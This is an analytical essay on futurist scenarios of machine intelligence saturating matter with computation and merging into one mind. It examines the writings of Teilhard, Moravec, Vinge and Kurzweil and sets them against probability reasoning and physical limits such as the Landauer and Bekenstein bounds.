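# Machine intelligence filling its surroundings and merging into one mind: the scenarios and what they assume

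## The two claims and the assumptions behind them

Some writers on the long-term future expect self-improving machines to keep improving until most of the matter and energy around them serves as computing equipment. Several also expect the minds running on this equipment to merge into one. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote well-known versions of this scenario. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined an era in which parts of one self can merge with parts of another.

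The story makes two separate claims, one about saturation and one about merger. *Saturation* is the state in which nearly all usable matter and energy in a region is used for computation. The region may be a planet, a solar system or a galaxy, and the claim is much stronger for a galaxy than for a planet. *Merger* is the process by which two or more separate minds become one. Either could happen without the other.

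### One without the other

Machine intelligence could fill the solar system without even starting to merge into one mind. Some thousands of years from now, swarms of computers around the Sun might catch almost all of its light, with ten thousand owners running them. These owners might trade, encrypt everything, take one another's sunlight when they can get away with it, and share neither memory nor purpose.

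The rivalry in this picture has some theoretical support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, reports a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which space colonisers with no common authority race outward and burn up the resources they find. The racers might or might not spend those resources on computing, but they clearly would not need to be one mind to use everything up.

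Suppose surgeons on an Earth much like today's ran a cable between two people's brains, and after some months of learning the pair had a single train of conscious thought with access to both sets of memories. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes such a case and calls it coalescence. Its model is the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of one brain. Sotala and Valpola guess that a link between two brains would need at least millions of connections, and they admit to passing over most of the engineering. If the link worked, two minds would become one without adding any computers to the world.

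### The six assumptions

For saturation and then merger to occur, six things have to hold.

1. **Self-improvement continues well past human level.** The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine still. The process could nevertheless stall, if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.
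2. **It becomes physical growth and not only better software.** A program might grow a thousand times more capable on the chips it already has. Saturation takes mines, factories, power plants and eventually rockets.
3. **Physics leaves room for that growth.** Computers need energy and give off heat, and signals between them travel no faster than light.
4. **No rule, rival or choice stops it.** A treaty could cap the growth, and so could an opponent with weapons. Or the machines and their owners might simply decide that they have enough.
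5. **The parts have the means and a reason to link closely.** Two systems may lack a common format for their memories. They may also have one and prefer to keep their secrets.
6. **Close linking yields one mind and not a society.** People have linked themselves by speech, writing, telephone and internet, and there are still billions of them.

Saturation, as described in the scenarios, requires the first four assumptions. A merged global mind, meaning one mind that spans a saturated world, requires all six. The example of the two people with the cable requires only small, local versions of the last two.

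### What a chain does to confidence

A reader may find each of the six quite likely and still have good reason to doubt the whole. Suppose that every assumption gets a probability of 80 percent, on the condition that all the earlier ones have come true. The probability of the whole chain is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26 percent. The first four alone come to about 41 percent, so on these numbers saturation is more likely than not to fail, and merger on top of it fails about three times in four.

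The 26 percent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the probability of any of the six steps. The result depends heavily on the probability assumed for each step. Assuming 90 percent per step gives 53 percent for the whole chain, and assuming 50 percent gives less than 2 percent.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues in the same way, assigning conditional probabilities to a series of premises about advanced AI. Its author puts the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking systems by 2070 at more than 10 percent. The paper also describes a weakness of this method, which is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the total. The six assumptions above have the same weakness. If each were split into two steps, and each step kept at 80 percent, the total would drop to 7 percent although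 nothing about the world had changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the error. His example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's logic implied a 50 percent chance of passing each of the other two, and so a 25 percent chance of the nomination. Prediction markets put it at 74 percent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone first thought, so the odds for the remaining stages should rise. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* calculates that the market price required something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates, then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident to most careful people at the time.

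The 80 percent given to close linking, one of the six assumptions, must therefore apply to a world where self-improving machines have already filled their surroundings. That world would differ from ours in many ways, so today's intuitions about what machines would want or could do may be unreliable there.

A chain of assumptions also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats its own estimate as a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. The same is true here, since people of ordinary intelligence might fill the solar system with computers over many thousands of years without runaway self-improvement, and assumption 1 would then be unnecessary. Multiplying the probabilities is still worthwhile, because a vivid story makes it easy to overlook how many things have to go right, and the calculation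 requires listing them.

### Degrees of unity

The last assumption depends on what "one mind" means, since two minds can be united in some respects and separate in others. We can distinguish five degrees of unity.

| Degree | What the parts have in common | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging messages | Signals pass between them; each keeps its own aims and records | A shopper and a stallholder haggling over a price |
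| Shared goals | They want the same outcome | A lifeboat crew during a rescue |
| Shared memory | What one part records, the others can use | Nurses on different shifts who work from the same patient's chart |
| One agent | They decide and act as a unit | A company that signs a contract and has to keep it, whatever its staff think |
| One subject of experience | There is a single point of view, felt from the inside | A person who hears a song with both ears and hears one song |

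The degrees are ordered roughly by increasing closeness, but a system can reach one degree and miss a lower one. The lifeboat crew share a goal but very little memory. Sotala and Valpola imagine an extreme version of the reverse, in which merged minds have traded or stolen so much from one another that they all hold nearly the same knowledge, but remain opponents because they differ in what they ultimately want.

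The hardest gap to judge is between being one agent and being one subject of experience. A company acts as a unit, but few people think it feels anything beyond what its employees feel. Sotala and Valpola write that a coalesced mind formed by linking brains could have one conscious thought process or several, depending on how engineers build the link. So assumption 6 has a weaker reading, in which the linked parts come to act as one agent, and a stronger reading, in which they come to have one experience. The weaker reading may be all that matters to someone who has to bargain with the resulting system, but anyone thinking of joining it would care a good deal about the stronger one.

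### Takeoff, singleton and three forms of superintelligence

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater intelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by speed, in the chapter covered by the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Takeoffs also differ in how many actors lead them. Speed affects this number, since a fast takeoff leaves rivals little time to catch up with whoever started first.

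If one actor does pull far enough ahead, the result may be a *singleton*, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. Bostrom writes that it "need not be monolithic"; it may contain an enormous number of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. One can accept that forecast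 and still think merger very unlikely, because a world republic would have a single government but billions of separate minds.

The idea of a singleton also reveals a tension among the six assumptions. Growth continues most easily when nobody has the power to stop it, as in a world of rivals, but rivals have little reason to open their memories to each other. A singleton could link its parts with much less fear of betrayal, but it could also end the race for resources, which Bostrom counts among the advantages of having one. The likelihood of close linking therefore depends on why nothing stopped the growth. Merger looks harder if no one could stop it and easier if a single authority wanted the growth, though that authority might still prefer to govern many separate minds.

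Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of *superintelligence*, meaning intellect far beyond human level. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects and does best on tasks that can be split among many workers at once. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better ones.

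The collective form matters most for merger because it shows that a system can be superintelligent and remain a society. But communication between its parts slows it down. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. Delays of that kind might push the parts of a collective toward closer links, or toward smaller groups that talk to each other less. The starting form also does not determine the final one, since any of the three could in time develop the technology to build the others.

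### Which evidence bears on which assumption

The written scenarios need to be read before they are tested, because they do not all make the same claim and some leave several of the six assumptions unstated.

Physics is the natural place to start testing the assumptions, because a physical impossibility would rule out a scenario regardless of what anyone wanted. Calculations of energy, heat and signal speed bear directly on assumption 3. They also bear on assumption 5, because light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, and a very fast mind spread over that distance would spend most of its time waiting for signals between its parts.

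Having room to grow does not mean that machine intelligence will grow. The main evidence on assumptions 1 and 2 comes from growth models, which economists and AI researchers use to study whether self-improvement speeds up or gradually stops, and whether it extends to factories and power plants. These models bear on assumption 4 only when they include rivals or rules.

The growth models do not cover the incentives to merge. The "reason" half of assumption 5 concerns whether separate minds in a world full of computing would gain by joining, and whether they could trust each other enough to do it. The arguments about this are mostly theoretical.

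Three bodies of work bear on assumption 6. Philosophers and scientists have conflicting theories of what makes many parts into one mind, so whether a planet-sized system would be one mind depends on which theory is right. Studies of divided and linked brains come closest to a direct test, though on a tiny scale, and they also show how far methods of linking brains have advanced. Experiments with groups of people and groups of AI agents can measure whether a group solves problems as a unit. These experiments cover the lower and middle degrees of unity but reveal little about experience.

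Observation bears on several assumptions at once. Current data centre construction gives some early evidence on assumptions 2 and 4, though only over a few years on one planet. Astronomy gives evidence on a far larger scale. If saturation were easy and technological civilisations common, some older civilisation should have rebuilt its surroundings by now in a way that telescopes could detect. An absence of such signs would count against either the first four assumptions taken together or the existence of anyone to do the rebuilding, without showing which.

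## Written scenarios from Teilhard to Kurzweil

The oldest of these scenarios are about merging into one mind. They focus on people and the networks between them, with little about turning matter into computers. Moravec and Kurzweil later started from machines and matter, and wrote much less about merger.

### Joining minds on one planet

The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), described a layer of thinking substance forming around the Earth. He called it the *noosphere*, from the Greek word for mind. He wrote that evolutionary lineages kept diverging until humans reversed the trend, because creatures that can reflect on their own thoughts tend to communicate and eventually to unite. In his account, a growing population on the Earth's limited surface presses people closer together and makes them depend on one another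 more each year. Schools and libraries pass on knowledge that chromosomes cannot carry. Inventions build on other inventions until all the machines on Earth tend to form one mechanism, which frees people from manual labour to do research. Teilhard called the result, with radio, television and the first electronic computers added, a "Brain of brains".

Teilhard noted that the collective brain differs from an ordinary one mainly in that each of its units is already a thinking person, whereas brain cells do not think. He granted that no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared, but he expected a focal point to form eventually, perhaps after several million years, and believed that people would become freer by joining it. He argued that growing unanimity has to reach a natural limit, just as a cone has an apex. But things can draw closer indefinitely without becoming one. Two market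 towns, for example, may trade until their prices, slang and opinions are almost the same and still be separate towns.

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had already raised a different doubt. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen recounts in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that Spencer called society an organism but thought it differed from an animal in one fundamental way, because only a small part of an animal is conscious, while every member of a society is.

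Four decades after Teilhard, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn proposed a mechanism in *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), available on the Principia Cybernetica Web. The manifesto draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is the *metasystem transition*, in which several systems join and a new level of control appears above them. Single cells became animals this way, and intelligent animals became human society.

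Turchin and Joslyn expected integration to continue in width, leading to a world society with a world government, and in depth, with people connecting their nervous systems directly to form "human super-beings". The second resembles the coalescence that Sotala and Valpola describe. Its attraction is immortality, since Turchin and Joslyn regard a person as a form of organisation that could survive even if every part of the original body were replaced.

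They did not expect all of humanity to become one super-being. They compared evolution to a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises, noting that plankton and other simple organisms still make up most of Earth's living matter. They thought joining had to be a free choice, and that probably only a small part of humankind would make it. The rest would live on as "human plankton" while the integrated part took control of the universe, because mortal people were unlikely to spend fifty generations in a rocket to reach a star.

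Turchin and Joslyn worried about freedom, but took comfort from the fact that cells keep metabolising and dividing inside a body. But a healthy body tightly controls when its cells divide, and cells that escape this control can become a cancer. Heylighen notes that biologists think transitions from separate individuals to an integrated whole are rare and difficult, because a group needs some way to stop free riders, who take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing. He answers that people in close contact press one another to conform, and that groups with cooperative rules then outcompete the others. That competition can't happen once a single group spans the planet, because it has no rivals.

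In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) treated the Web, then about five years old, as the beginning of a *global brain*, meaning people and machines that process information together as one system on a planetary scale. People still made every link on the Web by hand, and Heylighen and Bollen proposed that links adjust automatically. Links would strengthen or weaken depending on how many readers followed them, much as connections between nerve cells strengthen with use. If a reader went from page A to page B and then to page C, the system would also try a direct link from A to C and a return link from B to A, keeping only the new links that gathered enough traffic. In an experiment, readers' choices turned a randomly connected web of words into a network organised by meaning.

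A second mechanism, *spreading activation*, does the searching. Pages receive a starting score for their relevance to a question, and they pass the score along their links. A page *j* that the search reaches gets the total

a_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i,

where a_i is the score of a page *i* that links to it and w_ij is the strength of that link. Heylighen and Bollen imagine someone whose dog keeps licking a mirror. There may be no page about dogs licking mirrors, but activation can spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching". To put invented numbers on it, a page about animals that touch glass might receive 0.4 from each of the three. Its total of 1.2 would beat a page about dog food that received 0.8 from "dog" and nothing else.

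From there they expected the Web to start forming new concepts of its own. Implants would eventually carry thoughts between users' brains and the network so smoothly that no border remained between the two. To persuade people to take part, Heylighen and Bollen suggest letting only those who supply knowledge to the system use it. People can supply knowledge without losing it, as when someone shares a recipe.

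Goals are harder to share because they can conflict, as when two families want the last house in a village. Heylighen and Bollen left the merging of conflicting goals and values as an open problem, and declined to make a prediction because the obstacles were so large. Their mechanism produces shared memory but not shared goals. The Web's later history fits this. Heylighen describes Wikipedia, which had over three million English articles by 2010, as approaching the planetary memory that the novelist H. G. Wells had hoped for in the 1930s, but still far from an active, autonomous global brain. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he even expects closer integration to come with more autonomy for individuals and weaker hierarchies.

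### Filling space without a single mind

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) describes how economic competition could lead machine intelligence to fill its surroundings. Robots take over space exploration because human bodies are unfit for it. Organisations of ever more intelligent robots then spread out and rebuild whatever they occupy. As their territory grows, raw frontier makes up a smaller share of it, so organisations must make better use of the matter they already hold to get ahead. Moravec compares this to the miniaturisation that made the computers of his day a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Eventually every bit of activity is a meaningful computation, and the inhabited part of the universe has become a *cyberspace*. He estimates that the atoms of the solar system alone could store 10³⁰ cities of a million people each.

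Geometry supports the step about the frontier. Suppose the settled region is a ball and its newest layer is one light year thick. That layer makes up about 27 percent of the ball's volume when the radius is ten light years, and about 3 percent when it is a hundred. The step from there to computing is weaker, because Moravec takes for granted that computing is the most competitive use of matter. In some circumstances, a competitor might gain more by using a kilogram of matter as a weapon or as fuel for another ship.

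The inhabitants of Moravec's cyberspace are programs as clever as people and human minds copied into computers. They trade their work for memory space and computing cycles in something like a free market. Some convert raw parts of the universe into more cyberspace. Others do physics or engineering, lend out resources as banks do, make art, or broker deals for a commission. An inhabitant that earns too little shrinks and disappears, or merges with another venture. Moravec's closest comparison is the way companies grow, break up and consolidate.

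In Moravec's scenario, machine intelligence fills its surroundings without becoming a single mind. Mergers happen for the same reasons that firms merge, and break-ups happen too. Moravec does not explain why one firm never buys all the others, but his remarks on speed suggest a possible reason. Signals do not travel faster when minds think faster, so the delay between two fixed places feels longer to a faster mind. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to get from the Moon to the Earth. That wait would feel like more than 20 minutes to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and like 15 days to one that thinks a million times faster. With delays that long, a head office has to let its distant branches run themselves.

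Copied humans do badly in this market. Moravec compares them to a deep-sea diver among acrobatic dolphins. They need simulated bodies and familiar-looking surroundings, which take computing time. To keep up, they might discard the simulated body and then replace parts of their thinking with ones bought from the AIs, until nothing human was left. This pressure acts on each mind separately and makes minds more alike without merging them.

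In one passage, Moravec places minds inside other minds. He writes that if a very powerful mind recalled someone from the distant past in enough detail, that person would be as alive in the recollection as anywhere else. The two would share hardware, but presumably each would still have a separate point of view.

### Minds whose edges move

Vinge gave four routes to what he called the *Singularity*, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which our old models stop working. Engineers might build superhuman computers. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain.

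The network route is the most relevant to merger, but Vinge says little about how it would work. He observes that connectivity, bandwidth, archives and computer speed were all increasing, and he suggests that designers of team software should regard the group as a "combination organism". Excellent software alone does not turn a team into a single mind, and he does not say what else the team would need.

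He says more about what would happen to the self. Superhuman minds would communicate at many different bandwidths, some far higher than speech. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Vinge wonders whether the bandwidth of a connection could distinguish self from others. Merger would then come in degrees, and a mind might join another for an afternoon and then leave. But bandwidth alone is surely not enough. Two data centers may exchange enormous backup files every night without sharing any thoughts, so the effect of the signals on the receiver must also matter.

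Vinge thought that even a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a Society of Mind, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many smaller agents. Some of its parts might be as capable as a human, and a few of those might do nothing but process signals. Such an intelligence could act as one agent without being a single subject of experience.

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) later added another route, *Digital Gaia*, in which people and everything they make contain networked sensors, processors and devices that act on their surroundings. He considered this path clear-cut and credible. It would bring computing to nearly every object but use little of their matter for it, since a chip built into a chair is only a small part of the chair. Digital Gaia therefore falls well short of saturation, even on one planet.

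Machine intelligence also does not have to become a single mind. Vinge compares the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of complex new life forms about half a billion years ago. He asks whether a similar variety of minds will appear or whether the first movers will block the rest. If the first movers did block the rest, the outcome might resemble a singleton.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In 1993 he imagined hardware improvement levelling off because nobody could automate the design work. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) half-jokingly proposed a law in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same small step, and a thousandfold increase would add about ten steps. Self-improvement would continue, but it would soon feel very slow.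 He still thought the Singularity was the most likely future, barring a catastrophe. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he repeated those dates in 2010.

He argues that nobody can stop the process because each advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Critics replied that every runaway process in the real world meets resistance. Parts break, power supplies fail, and a small group of superhuman minds would still share a planet with billions of possibly angry people. This reply barely weakens the first of the six assumptions, because a mind that can outthink everyone may still depend on a power supply. It counts more against unlimited physical growth.

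Vinge holds that the world after the Singularity is largely unknowable. If he is right, his own remarks about merging selves can hardly be more than suggestions, and he mostly offers them as questions.

### Dates for the solar system

Kurzweil is the most definite of these writers about growth. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, divides history according to where information resides. In the first four epochs it resides in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. The fifth begins when people combine their intelligence with their machines. Kurzweil calls this a merger, but people could each combine with a machine and still remain separate from one another. In the sixth epoch intelligence spreads out from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as possible.

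Kurzweil explains the spread in a 2002 talk, *The Intelligent Universe*, published by Edge. Intelligence can grow "in", by computing with smaller and smaller pieces of matter, or "out", by using more matter. So far it has mostly grown inward, as engineers shrank transistors, although factories also make more chips every year. Kurzweil expects engineers to compute with molecules and then with structures smaller than atoms. At that scale, shrinking further becomes very hard, and growth turns mainly outward. He estimates that intelligence will saturate the Earth and the solar system sometime in the 22nd century. Elon Musk's recent talk of a "sentient sun" belongs to the same tradition.

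Kurzweil's confidence comes from exponential growth. The Kurzweil Library chapter describes a man's lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when he goes on holiday and all of it seven doublings later, since 2⁷ = 128. The story illustrates saturation well, including the limit that the shore puts on growth, but it omits anyone who might remove the pads.

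As evidence that progress has long been speeding up, Kurzweil plots important events in the history of life and technology from fifteen lists by different compilers. The gaps between events shrink steadily toward the present. But the compilers may share a bias. People remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so the lists would probably thin out toward the past even if the pace of change had been constant.

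The boldest date comes later in the Edge talk, where Kurzweil says that intelligence could saturate the whole universe within 300 years. He takes computing capacity to grow at least a thousandfold every decade, so thirty decades multiply it by

(10³)³⁰ = 10⁹⁰.

The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe holds about 10⁹⁰ bits. Kurzweil's scenario for rapid spread beyond the solar system requires a way around the speed of light, perhaps through shortcuts such as wormholes, which he labels a conjecture. His date for the solar system does not depend on this. If the speed of light is a limit, he says, the spread farther out will be slow. Even at that speed, machines would cover only 300 light years in 300 years, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. In 2005 he still called any way around the limit highly speculative, though he saw hints that one might exist.

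Kurzweil is much less definite about whether all this intelligence would be one mind. He writes that two machines, or a million, can pool their resources and memories to become one, and then separate again. They can even do both at the same time, which he compares to falling in love. He describes this as an ability, without saying there how often machines would use it or for how long. In the Edge talk he asks whether the intelligence filling the universe will be many beings, one being, or all of us merged, but he does not choose.

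Kurzweil's epochs follow information, but the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson argues that energy flow is a better measure of complexity, because scientists can measure it in a star, a plant or a city, while information is hard to define for all three. He compares things by the energy that passes through each kilogram every second. The figure is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun and about 15 for a human brain, so the two measures agree on some of the ranking. They could diverge in the far future if, as Moravec expects, computation uses as little energy as possible. His cyberspace might then keep rising on a scale of information while falling on Chaisson's.

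### Six scenarios and six assumptions

The table shows how each scenario treats the six assumptions behind saturation and merger. "Argued" means the text gives reasons for the assumption, good or bad. "Assumed" means the scenario needs the assumption but the text gives no reasons for it. "In part" marks a weaker version of the assumption, such as the chips of Digital Gaia. "Open" marks a question the author raises or leaves unsettled. "Silent" means the scenario does not rely on the assumption.

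| Assumption | Noosphere | Super-beings | Global brain | Cyberspace | Singularity | Six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-improvement goes well past human level | Argued | Assumed | Argued | Assumed | Argued | Argued |
| 2. It becomes physical growth | Silent | Assumed | Silent | Argued | In part | Argued |
| 3. Physics leaves room | Silent | Assumed | Silent | Argued | Silent | Argued |
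| 4. Nothing stops it | Argued | Open | Open | Assumed | Argued | Assumed |
| 5. The parts link closely | Argued | Argued | Argued | In part | Argued | Argued |
| 6. One mind results | Argued | Rejected | Open | Rejected | Open | Open |

Some entries in the table simplify their sources. In Teilhard's scenario, humanity improves itself with the help of machines. Turchin and Joslyn reject a single mind for all of humanity, though each of their super-beings might be one. Moravec describes a universe "teeming" with separate minds but never argues against a universal one, a distinction the table leaves out.

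None of the six argues for every assumption. Kurzweil comes closest, but he leaves the last one open. Only Teilhard argues for a single mind, but his noosphere never turns other worlds into computers. The idea of a merged mind spanning a saturated solar system therefore comes from readers combining several texts. The scenarios do not combine easily. In Moravec's, competition between separate owners fills space with computing. If the owners merged early, that motive would disappear, and the single mind would need another reason to keep building.

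### What a coherent story can establish

A written scenario can show that its parts fit together. Moravec's describes a universe saturated with computing that has a working economy and no obvious contradiction. Anyone who claims that such a universe *must* become one mind has to explain what is wrong with his scenario. The manifesto makes a similar case for partial merger, since a few super-beings and a large unmerged population could plausibly coexist.

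How likely any of this is remains a separate question, and each added detail, such as Moravec's bankers and brokers, is one more thing that could turn out differently. The writers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they read one another. Turchin titled his main book in tribute to Teilhard, and Heylighen joined Turchin and Joslyn's project in 1990. Vinge cited Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain, and Kurzweil cited both Vinge and Moravec.

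The near-term dates are the easiest part to check. Vinge's predicted range ends in 2030, and Kurzweil expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Even if both forecasts came true, they would support only the first assumption.

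## Calculations from physics: how much computing fits, and how closely it can be linked

Readers can check Moravec's figure of 10³⁰ cities in one solar system because it depends on a count of atoms rather than on assumptions about what robots might want. Similar arithmetic shows how much power those cities would need, how hot they would get and how long their messages would take.

### How many bits the matter can hold

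Moravec starts with about 10⁵⁶ atoms in the solar system and assumes that every hundred atoms store one bit. He estimates that a human brain takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, and he allows a thousand times more for a simulated body and its surroundings. A person then needs 10¹⁸ bits and a city of a million people needs 10²⁴, so the solar system holds

10⁵⁶ ÷ 100 ÷ 10²⁴ = 10³⁰ cities.

A hundred atoms per bit is a cautious assumption. DNA already stores a bit in 32 atoms, according to *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the physical limits on very large computers. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's design for a molecular memory uses about ten atoms per bit.

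The count of atoms is more doubtful, because nearly all of them are in the Sun, and a civilisation that turned the Sun into memory would need another source of power. The planets, moons and asteroids together have about 10⁵⁴ atoms, which lowers the total by two orders of magnitude, to 10²⁸ cities. Most of those atoms are hydrogen and helium in the giant planets, which make poor building material. Sandberg estimates the mass of the remaining material at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, which is roughly 5 × 10⁵¹ atoms, or 5 × 10²⁵ cities. The population Moravec describes would therefore still be enormous if more than 99.99 percent of his material were unusable.

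The ultimate limits are far higher than one bit per hundred atoms. The *Bekenstein bound*, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is the largest amount of information that a region of space can hold:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2).

Here I is the number of bits, E is the energy in the region (including the energy of its mass), R is the region's radius, c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre ball, the bound is about 10⁴² bits.

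Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses the result that a system with energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly different state. One kilogram of mass has an energy, mc², of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Neither limit is a sensible target for engineers. Matter reaches the Bekenstein bound only when it collapses into a black hole, and nobody knows whether a black hole can run a program. Lloyd's top speed requires all the computer's mass to become usable energy, so its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Removing its errors would require a power flow of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts through a one-litre box, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. For ordinary matter, Lloyd estimates about 10²⁵ bits and 10⁴⁰ operations a second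 per kilogram. Even this speed is extremely optimistic if the operations give off heat. If each one erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over 200 times the sunlight that the whole Earth absorbs.

### How much computing the Sun can power

Erasing information costs energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states of the cell have become one. The laws of physics do not let the difference between two states simply vanish, so the lost information has to go into the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy this takes, now known as the *Landauer limit*:

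E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If every joule went into erasing bits at that price, the total would be

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

This is small compared with the number of bits that the solar system's matter could store. The table shows how long it would take to erase all of those bits once using the Sun's full power.

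| Matter used for memory | Bits | Cities of a million | Time to erase every bit once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's whole solar system | 10⁵⁴ | 10³⁰ | About 3 months |
| Everything except the Sun | 10⁵² | 10²⁸ | About 21 hours |
| The same, without hydrogen and helium | 5 × 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10²⁵ | About 6 minutes |

Moravec counted how many cities could be stored in matter, but running them is much harder. A human brain uses about 20 watts. With hardware no more efficient than the brain, the Sun could run about 2 × 10²⁵ people, or 2 × 10¹⁹ cities. For every running city, half a billion others could be stored in the matter of the planets. Better hardware would narrow this gap, but a solar system that had turned all its matter into computers would probably leave most of them idle most of the time. If saturation requires the matter to compute, the supply of energy limits it much sooner than the supply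 of atoms.

Catching all the Sun's light takes a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) describes his version, in which the mass of Jupiter forms a shell two or three metres thick, at a temperature suitable for life. We are far from building one. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) reports that the solar panels then orbiting the Earth had an area of roughly 0.1 square kilometres and blocked about one part in 10¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

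Robert Bradbury, who wrote an influential early discussion of star-powered computers, imagined several shells nested like Russian dolls, with each outer shell running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. He called this a *Matrioshka brain*. Wright finds little or no advantage in the nesting. To see why, suppose that starlight arrives at temperature Tₛ, the inner shell gives off its heat at T₁ and the outer shell at T₂. The number of bits an ideal shell can erase is proportional to the difference between 1/T for the heat it gives off and 1/T for the energy it takes in. Together the two shells manage

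(1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/Tₛ,

and a single shell at T₂ would do exactly as well.

A colder shell erases more bits per joule, but it has to be bigger, because cold surfaces radiate heat slowly. Sandberg calculated that the best radius for a shell in today's universe, where space is at about 3 K, is 6.8 × 10¹⁴ metres, a distance light from the Sun would take 26 days to cover. His formula gives about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ erasures a second at that size, roughly 27 times the figure for 300 K. The paper prints a number about thirty times higher, which seems to be a mistake. Sandberg calls the design far too large to be practical.

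Wright's earlier paper, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), also finds strongly diminishing returns from size. The temperature of a large shell falls only with the fourth root of its area, so computing ten times as fast takes about 10,000 times the area. His 2023 paper concludes that builders who are short of material should make the sphere small and hot. A shell at 1,000 K could do about a quarter as much computing as one at 300 K, with less than 1 percent of the area. It would also be one-eleventh as wide, so its parts could exchange messages eleven times as fast.

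### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. A machine can avoid it by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Addition, for example, is reversible if the machine keeps one of the two numbers along with the sum, because it can subtract 5 from 12 to recover the 7. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run this way. In *reversible computing*, each step draws energy from a store such as a battery and returns it afterwards, so in principle a computer could do any amount of computing without giving off heat.

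Real machines would still give off some heat. They make errors, and correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, which is a form of erasure. They also have to interact with the outside world, where events seldom run backwards. Sandberg thinks the heat from both sources could be modest if the machines stored their bits securely and interacted little with their surroundings.

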